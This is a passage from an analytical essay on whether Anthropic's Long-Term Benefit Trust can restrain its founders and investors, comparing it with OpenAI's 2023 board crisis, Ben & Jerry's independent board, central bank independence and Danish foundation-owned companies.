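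The trustees can ask for any information they reasonably need, though Anthropic may withhold confidential customer data or refuse a request that would cost far more than it was worth. They also get five days' notice of certain major transactions, compared with sixty for the guardians in the model clause described earlier. Five days gives them time to object, but hardly enough to replace the directors who approved the deal.

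Anthropic wanted the trust to be hard to undo, but thought it was unlikely to get such a structure right on the first try, so it allowed for changes. The trustees could agree to changes with the stockholders or, until the trust could elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and said the required majority would rise as the trust's power grew, but didn't say how large that majority was.

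### The case that investors could switch it off

Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitored AI companies' safety commitments on his site AI Lab Watch, argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless. If a few large investors could assemble the required majority, the trustees could not do anything those investors strongly disliked. The investors might never need to vote, since the trustees could avoid opposing them if they expected to lose their powers for it.

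Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware in June 2024 and reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024) that there were two ways to reach the vote needed to change the trust's rights. The Series A stock in the table belonged to Anthropic's earliest outside investors, and preferred stock is the kind that private companies usually sell to investors.

| Way to reach the required vote | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
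|---|---|---|
| Founders and investors voting separately | A majority of the founders' voting stock, of Series A stock and of other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting stock, 50% of Series A and 75% of other voting preferred stock |
| Everyone voting together, except the trust | 75% of all votes | 85% of all votes |

Either way, three-quarters of the directors also had to agree. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so once the trust had elected three, at least two of them would have had to agree to weaken the trust. Stein-Perlman thought this protected the trust well against changes to the charter. But the trustees also operate under a separate trust agreement, which he couldn't see, and he suspected that most of the stockholders' power over the trust came from that agreement.

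He had also worried that stockholders could control the trust through their right to enforce it. He later wrote, in the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, that an independent person had told him the right was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He hadn't verified this.

The 2024 charter left a gap in the founders' self-binding, though this doesn't mean the trust was powerless. The trustees had no vote, so founders who changed their minds could have weakened the trust with the support of investors, who might also have gained from the change, and enough directors.

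Fried and Reiter think the failsafe, which they call a "kill switch", may have been wise. Most critics fear that guardians will give in to investors, but Fried and Reiter also fear that guardians who answer to nobody will do too much and damage their own cause. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted an independent board with power to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value. The decision also led to the result the board was trying to prevent, because in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently.

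Fried and Reiter interpret the 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman in the same way. It nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors and ended with Altman back in charge and several of the most safety-minded researchers leaving to start possible competitors. Anthropic's investors, by contrast, can remove guardians who go too far. Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, as Fried and Reiter partly concede. Fried was also an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

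They expect investors to use their power to overrule the trust when its directors behave unreasonably, but not when humanity is really in danger. That assumes investors could tell the difference. Anthropic's own tests for biological risk were inconclusive, and directors who held back a very profitable model on evidence like that would look unreasonable to many stockholders. The trust is most at risk of being overruled when the danger is uncertain and caution is expensive, which is also when its judgement is most useful.

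### Five kinds of stock

Anthropic rearranged these powers for its listing in November 2026. Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
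| T | The trust | Four of the seven directors, with a limit on one of them | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | General matters, including the other three directors, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

In 2024, Stein-Perlman couldn't tell who held the various kinds of voting stock. The prospectus discloses some of this. Zinner reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.4%, before a small dilution, and that both hold Class N stock. They can't outvote the trust, but they can still pressure Anthropic as suppliers and lenders.

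### Removing a director

The founders' share determines the election of three directors. The trust elects the other four and can normally remove them, but its power over one "designated" seat is limited. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat. It can also reject the trust's removal of the designated director without cause, meaning without an accusation of misconduct. The employees then vote on the matter, presumably with their Class E stock.

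This one seat could decide who runs the company. Suppose the trust wants the board to replace Dario Amodei as chief executive, and the three directors whom the founders elected oppose it. The trust then needs the votes of all four of its own directors. If the designated director sides with the founders, the trust will want to replace him, but he is the one director it can't freely remove. The nominating committee can protect him. Its members include Daniela Amodei, a founder and the chief executive's sister. Anthropic could appoint her because stock exchange rules exempt it from having an independent committee, according to KSL. If the employees agree with the committee, the designated director stays and the chief executive keeps his majority on the board.

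Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. The designated seat gives them one way to do so, at least when that director's vote is decisive. The committee can block the trust's choice, but that doesn't mean it can put its own candidate in the seat. The founders also need the employees' support to prevail in a dispute over the seat.

Employees are a questionable choice to settle disputes about a structure meant to resist financial pressure, because many of them own shares. But they know more about Anthropic than public investors do, and some took their jobs because of its safety promises. They might well support the trust if it had good evidence of danger.

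The protection for the designated director seems to have come with the listing. In May 2026 Fried and Reiter believed that the trust could remove any of its directors, with or without cause. They also listed Daniela Amodei as one of the four directors the trust had elected. In October, the pseudonymous LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) instead inferred, partly by elimination, that the ordinary stockholders had elected her and that Chris Liddell, a former Microsoft finance chief, held one of the trust's seats. Amodei is a founder, so if Fried and Reiter were right, the trust was relying on a founder to help check the founders.

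The trust's fourth seat was also vacant in October, according to loops, which left its directors with three of six votes. The charter at that time let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust had the right to a majority of the board but didn't have one until it filled the seat.

### Amending the trust

The founders may not be able to rewrite the trust with their 50.1% alone, because changes to the trust may need a different vote. The current rule for changing it is hard to establish.

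The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 had no provision for stockholders to override the trust when loops examined it. Stockholders could convert Class T into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes. If the 2023 failsafe still existed, it had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. The trust was apparently a party to an unpublished voting agreement, which loops thought might restrict its choice of directors.

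Anthropic adopted a new charter for the listing. Under it, Class T stock has no expiry date, but KSL reports that Anthropic has planned for the stock possibly ceasing to exist or passing to someone outside the mission, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". In either case, the directors would still have to follow the public-benefit provisions.

It is unclear what majority can now change the trust without the trustees, whether the founders' special votes count towards that majority, and whether the directors must also agree. It is also unclear whether founders and employees could amend the trust together. The designated seat supports Mowshowitz's claim about overruling the trust, but not the stronger claim that they could abolish it.

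If the 85% rule from the 2024 charter still applied and the founders' Class F votes counted, outside investors could no longer use the kill switch alone, because all the Class A stock together has 49.9% of the votes. Using it would require the founders plus another 34.9% of the votes, which is about 70% of the Class A vote, from stockholders who might profit from using it.

If the rule excluded Class F, the founders could vote only their ordinary shares, and investors could threaten the trust without the founders' support. Neither version of the rule would satisfy a founder who wanted to bind herself, because neither requires the trustees' consent.

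### Releasing a model

The trust has even less direct power over release decisions, which most concern safety. Popular AI (2026) notes in the newsletter article *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The executives and their staff make release decisions under the board's supervision.

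Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. For most decisions, the trust can do this only indirectly. The trustees could advise against releasing a model, or replace directors who refused to stop the release, but the model might be on sale before the new directors met. According to Fried and Reiter, the trust can veto changes to the company's public purpose but has no veto on safety and security like the OpenAI foundation's.

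The scaling policy gives the trust a direct say in one kind of case, when Anthropic justifies a risky model by pointing to its rivals. This power is useful because that is the excuse race pressure is most likely to produce. But the trustees have no vote on changes to the policy, so they can't stop the board from taking the power away.

The board has its own safety and risk committee, whose members are Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. If loops is right about the seats, the trust elected both, so it would most naturally try to influence a release through them.

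Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. A missed target could cost Anthropic funding as well as lower its share price. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner found that $10 billion of Google's conditional financing was still to come after the listing. A director who voted for a delay might have to explain how the company would replace that money.

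### What the founders gained

Class F protects Anthropic's mission from investors who don't share it. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, which would give the seven of them roughly a tenth of the company. With only the votes from those shares, they could have lost elections for the three remaining directors, and the new directors might have opposed every costly precaution. Class F removes that risk, and issuing more shares doesn't reduce the founders' 50.1%.

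It also gives the founders more power. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes, and that the aim was to insulate them from outside shareholders. In October, ordinary stockholders elected two directors and holders of preferred stock elected one. The founders' share now decides all three. Investors no longer have a director of their own, and the trust appears to have lost some of its freedom to remove one of its four directors.

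Founder control is common among technology companies. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters report, compares Anthropic's arrangement to one at the software company Palantir. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Class F can therefore be explained without appealing to safety, although Anthropic gives a safety reason for it.

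Class F would suit a founder who feared only her investors, but it would be much less useful to one who feared her own later judgement, unless she also gave up any power to weaken the trust. The Anthropic founders kept the trust's right to elect a majority of the board, which is a real restraint, but they increased their own power just as the sums of money became enormous. This is better evidence that they were binding other people than that they were binding themselves.

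The founders restrain one another to some extent, because none of them can use the share alone. They vote it as a group, and if most of the remaining founders can't agree, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If public stockholders split 60 to 40 on a proposal, the founders' share does too, and the public in effect decides. But a founder who objects to a proposal on safety grounds may hesitate to cause a deadlock, because that would leave the decision to people who mostly bought their stock to make money.

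If four of the seven founders left their joint company, the other three would still hold 50.1% of the votes. Class F ends once the joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Public stockholders would then elect the three directors whom the founders now choose, while the trust would keep its right to elect the other four.

### The promise to give away 80%

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. The pledge is public, so breaking it would damage a founder's reputation, but it is unclear whether anyone could enforce it in court or when the founders must fulfill it. If there is no deadline, a founder could postpone the gift every year while still intending to make it.

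At the offering price of $83, a founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion. If releasing a model early raised the share price by 1%, she would gain about $200 million on paper if she had kept all her shares, or about $40 million if she had given away 80% of them. She would still have about $4 billion after the gift, and few people with that much money would change a decision for another $40 million, but her other motives would remain.

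In an ordinary company, a founder who gave away most of her shares would usually lose most of her votes too. That would bind her in a way the pledge alone does not, because other people could then overrule her. But Lichtenberg reports that under Class F, a founder could give away 98% of her shares and still have a say in the controlling vote. The remaining 2% would be worth about $400 million at the offering price.

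This combination has some merit. If the founders are going to control the company anyway, it is better that they have less to gain from a reckless launch, and they might never give away their shares if doing so meant losing control. But founders can keep the votes on shares they give away even without Class F. Rijo found in the exhibits to Anthropic's filing that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

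## Do independent guardians hold out under pressure?

Anthropic's trustees have never publicly opposed its founders, so the best evidence on how they might fare in a conflict comes from guardians elsewhere who started one. Some of those guardians lost despite having stronger legal powers than the trust has.

### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had about as much legal power as a guardian can have. Fried and Reiter point out that its directors chose their own successors, had full control of the business and owed investors no duty to make money. The six directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders: the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, and Tasha McCauley of RAND.

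At noon on Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and director. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft, which had committed up to $13 billion, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

Nobody went to court over the decision. The directors lost because other people controlled things the company couldn't do without.

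The first pressure came from OpenAI's managers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

The staff also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares, and the dismissal put the deal in doubt. The sale went through the following February at almost three times the price of a year earlier. An employee with shares worth $1 million at the old price could expect about $2.8 million, but probably only if the company survived intact.

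On the Sunday night, the directors appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and it promised jobs to everyone else at OpenAI who wanted to follow. This made a mass resignation much less risky for the staff and greatly weakened the directors' position. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran its servers, so if OpenAI had collapsed, the same people could have gone on building similar models at a company with no nonprofit in charge.

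On Monday almost the entire staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Fan and Nguyen put the number of signatures at nearly 670 out of 700 employees, and Fried and Reiter at 700 out of 770. The counts probably differ because people were still signing. Sutskever signed, three days after voting to dismiss Altman. So did Mira Murati, whom the board had initially chosen to replace him.

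By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again. D'Angelo was the only one of the six directors to keep his seat, and Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. As a concession to the old board, Altman stayed off the new one until March 2024.

The directors had given one reason for dismissing Altman, that he was "not consistently candid in his communications" with them. That is a serious complaint from a guardian, who depends on the chief executive for information. Fried and Reiter cite a report that the board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Gioino (2026) writes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that former directors testified in the 2026 Musk trial that Altman had misled them.

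Safety concerns may also have contributed to Altman's dismissal. He had reportedly clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. But the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings.

The episode is therefore poor evidence on whether a guardian could stop a dangerous release. The directors weren't trying to hold back a particular model, and they showed the staff no written evidence for their complaint. Employees who had joined for the mission might have reacted differently to test results showing that a model could help someone make a weapon. The episode does show that the power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use if nearly everyone who does the work would rather leave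 with him.

### Twenty-five years at Ben & Jerry's

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board of 11 directors. Nine of them chose their own successors, and Unilever couldn't remove them. This arrangement bound Unilever more than it bound the founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, who were giving up control anyway.

The board was responsible for the social mission and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought would damage the brand's integrity. Unilever kept control of finances and operations, and the right to appoint the chief executive, who controlled the staff.

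For two decades the directors and Unilever argued mostly in private. The directors say that in 2008 they persuaded Unilever to keep open a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, whose closure would have devastated the local economy. At other times they thought about suing.

The private arguments became public in July 2021, when the board decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank by not renewing the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold the ice cream in Israel. The chief executive added a promise to the company's announcement that it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board objected, but the website staff reported to him. A year later, Unilever gave Zinger permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

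The board sued and won a settlement that included $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups. In November 2024 it sued again, accusing Unilever of censoring its statements on Gaza and withholding some of the promised money. Unilever denied the claims.

Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. The new owner limited independent directors on Ben & Jerry's board to nine years, counting the years they had already served. That disqualified three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the two directors appointed by the owner. Mittal has sued for defamation, saying that the companies vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*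 (2026) reports that Magnum alleges she was abusive and discriminatory.

On 21 August 2026 a federal judge in New York, P. Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the board's ten claims and part of an eighth. He found that the directors' powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). The directors may still challenge the new rules on who can serve (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026).

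Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) describes their experience in fields such as civil rights, economic equity and free speech, so they aren't obviously hostile to the mission. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said the company had added them improperly, which the company denies.

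The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charity, says it will close by the end of 2026 because Magnum cut its funding. Magnum disputes this, and had said in July that it was "firmly committed" to funding the charity (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). Ben & Jerry's own sales grew 9% in the first three quarters of the year (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*).

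### How much one ice cream company can prove

Fried and Reiter call what happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI "double trouble", because the guardians hurt investors and also got the opposite of what they wanted. They argue that such guardians answer to nobody and have no incentive to pursue the mission well. A director whom investors could replace would hesitate to start a fight that might cost billions of dollars.

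The harm to investors is real but hard to measure. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value soon after the 2021 announcement, and Gioino reports that its shares were down by more than a fifth six months later. But Unilever also published disappointing results that July, as rising commodity prices cut its margins. Its chief executive announced his retirement in 2022 after Unilever failed to buy part of the drug company GSK. The American states that sold their Unilever holdings in protest had owned almost $1 billion worth, less than 1% of a company then worth about $150 billion.

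The board failed, but it is an exaggeration to say it got the opposite of what it wanted. If it had done nothing, Zinger, who had sold the ice cream since the late 1980s, would presumably have gone on selling it. The board's decision turned his licence into ownership, which is worse from the board's point of view, but he lost the right to use the English name. Unilever also promised to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers.

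The same question arises at OpenAI, where Altman would have remained in charge if nobody had tried to dismiss him. Sutskever and Murati later left, which is better evidence that the dismissal backfired, because Fried and Reiter count them among the researchers most concerned with safety. But both stayed for months after the dismissal and might have left anyway.

Three companies are also a very small sample. Fried and Reiter leave out foundations whose missions suit their investors, which is reasonable because such foundations face no sharp conflict. But that leaves two failures and one company, Anthropic, whose guardians have not had a public fight. One of the failures came after the arrangement had worked tolerably well for two decades. Fried and Reiter also think the Ben & Jerry's directors had strayed from the "nonpartisan" mission in the company's articles. If they are right, the case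 supports giving guardians a narrower job at least as much as it supports letting investors dismiss them.

Fried told Gioino that people who design such a structure should "imagine successors who are not as congenial". A founder who hands power to a board that picks its own successors will eventually depend on people she has never met. The first independent directors at Ben & Jerry's had sat on its board before the company was sold, but Mittal became chair 18 years after the sale. Beck raised a similar problem about the Russian nobleman, whose wife would also have changed by the time he asked for her consent.

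### Anthropic's trustees

The quarrel at Ben & Jerry's went on in private for a long time, which is a reason not to read much into the trustees' silence. The trustees may be getting their way in private, or they may be backing away from disputes they would lose, as Fried told Gioino he expects them to.

In October 2026 the trust had four members, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. They were Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former central banker; and Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty.

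All four current trustees have led large organisations or projects, which should help them question executives. But none is known mainly for research on AI, so they will probably need other people's help to judge whether a model is dangerous. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, had that expertise, but he left in 2024 for a government post.

Of the five trustees Anthropic announced in 2023, only Shah remains. The most awkward departure was by a later trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Anthropic stresses that trustees hold no equity and are independent of management. Cuéllar may have been independent while he served, but a trustee who knows the company might hire him has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. The model clause described earlier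 has the same gap, because it stops guardians from owning shares but not from joining the company later.

The trustees have also been slow to use their main power, which is electing directors. They elected their first, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and announced a second, Reed Hastings of Netflix, a year later. By then Anthropic had apparently raised well over the $6 billion that entitled the trust to a third seat. The vacancy that loops noted in October 2026 came only weeks before the stock market listing. An empty seat leaves the board with one fewer director who doesn't owe the job to the founders, though a careful search takes time and a bad director could be worse than none.

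The clearest recent act of restraint came from management. Brady reports that Amodei held back the general release of new models and also delayed training the next one by at least six weeks to improve security and safeguards. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if progress by January was too slow. Delaying training comes closer to the old promise to pause than holding back releases alone. Brady's account doesn't mention the trust, so the delay is evidence that the chief executive is willing to stop, but not that the trustees could make him.

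### What central banks add

Central banking, Bernanke's old profession, offers much more evidence. In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. (Summers later joined OpenAI's board, after Altman's return.) They scored each central bank's independence by combining existing indexes based on factors such as who appointed the bank's leaders and whether it had to lend to the government.

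Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and around 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent ones. Alesina and Summers found no matching difference in growth or unemployment. They also found that output did not swing more in countries with independent banks, which is more encouraging than the larger swings Rogoff's model predicts.

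Independence may not have caused the low inflation, however. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of the 1920s, and a public that hates inflation may demand both stable prices and an independent bank. Adam Posen's argument that a central bank needs a coalition to defend it supports this explanation. New Zealand gave its central bank independence in 1989 and soon had low inflation, but inflation was already falling there and in many other countries.

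The law can also be a poor guide to how independent a central bank is in practice. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often governors lost their jobs was a better guide. Argentina's governors had four-year terms by law but lasted about a year on average, because by custom they left when the government or the finance minister changed. Even this measure is ambiguous, since high inflation can lead to a governor's dismissal as well as result from his weakness.

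Anthropic's trust would not look very secure by the same measure, because it has had at least nine trustees in little more than three years. But some left to take good jobs elsewhere, and nobody has shown that the company pushed any of them out.

The United States has recently tested how far the law protects its central bank. A president may remove a governor of the Federal Reserve only "for cause", a phrase the law doesn't define. In August 2025, after months of demanding lower interest rates, President Trump said he was removing Governor Lisa Cook over claims that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before she joined the Fed. Cook denied wrongdoing and sued. A judge let her stay in office during the case, and in October the Supreme Court declined to remove her before it heard arguments in January 2026. She kept voting on interest rates in the meantime. Bernanke, who had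 not yet joined Anthropic's trust, was among the former Fed chairs who urged the court to leave her in place.

In January 2026 the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, disclosed that the Justice Department had threatened him with criminal charges over his testimony about building repairs. He called this a pretext for punishing the Fed over interest rates. Powell's term as chair ended in May 2026, and Trump chose Kevin Warsh to succeed him. Legal protection made it harder to remove officials during their terms, but the president could still wait for those terms to end and choose their successors.

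A Fed governor's full term is 14 years, but Bernanke's term as a trustee is one year, and his fellow trustees decide whether to renew it.

### Foundations that own companies

Foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. A founder typically gives the foundation a controlling stake and can't take it back. The foundation can't change its charter without approval from the public authority that supervises it. This arrangement comes closer to the "no self-release" feature of the model clause than anything at Anthropic.

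Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that Danish companies owned by foundations replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than other companies. Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that listed foundation-owned companies in Denmark performed no worse than their peers. Founders may be more likely to give a foundation a healthy company than a failing one, which would explain some of the difference in survival. Still, these results count against the idea that a company must have a controlling owner with a personal fortune at stake to do well.

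Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, compared foundations and found that their companies did better financially where the foundation kept more distance, for instance by having different people on the two boards. OpenAI did the opposite when it put most of the foundation's directors on the company's board. It had other reasons for doing so, and financial performance is not the same as safety, but a foundation that does little except supervise seems to supervise better.

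In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation showed how forcefully such an owner can act. Novo Nordisk's shares had lost more than half their value since mid-2024 as its American rival Eli Lilly overtook it in weight-loss drugs. The foundation thought the board had been too slow to respond and wanted to replace much of it, while the board wanted more gradual change. On 21 October the chair and six other directors said they would leave. Just over three weeks later, shareholders elected the foundation's candidates, including its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had once run the company. The foundation has about 77% of the votes, which guaranteed the result.

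But the foundation was demanding better business results, which other shareholders also wanted. It didn't face a choice like the one between a profitable launch and a safe one, so Fried and Reiter exclude it from their comparison. We should not expect an AI company's guardian to win as easily when it asks investors to give up money.

### Who could leave, who knew and what the law did

| Guardian | Who could walk away | Who held the information | Did the law stand behind the guardian? | Result |
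|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Almost all the staff, with Microsoft ready to hire them | Executives; the board kept its own evidence private | Yes, but it couldn't make anyone stay | Altman back within five days |
| Ben & Jerry's independent directors | The owner, by selling the Israeli business | The owner's chief executive and staff | Only partly; they couldn't sue for the company | All lost their seats by early 2026 |
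| Anthropic's trustees | Staff, and partners that supply money and computing | Executives, though trustees can ask for information | Untested | No public conflict |
| Federal Reserve governors | Nobody in a position to replace the bank | The Fed's own economists | Yes, at least while Cook's case was before the courts | Cook still voting when the Supreme Court heard her case |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Investors, by selling shares that had already fallen | A foundation chair who had run the company | Yes, with a majority of votes | New board in just over three weeks |

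These cases differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but the Fed and the Novo Nordisk Foundation shared two advantages. Both had their own sources of information, and their opponents couldn't easily carry on without them. Trump could attack the Fed's governors but couldn't move interest-rate policy to another central bank, whereas OpenAI's staff could have moved their work to Microsoft.

Anthropic's position is mixed. Many competitors would hire its researchers, but an employee who left over a delay would have to give up working on Anthropic's models. In 2023, by contrast, Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff work close to what they already had. Amazon and Google sell Anthropic's models and supply its computing power, so the terms of their contracts matter for the trust.

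The law matters most in deciding who keeps the job during a dispute. Cook and Mittal both challenged their removal, but only Cook kept her vote while the courts considered her case. Mittal lost her seat at once, and the company appointed new directors before any court had decided whether the rule that disqualified her was valid. An AI company can release a model in far less time than a lawsuit takes, so a guardian who wins in court two years later may be too late to stop the release.
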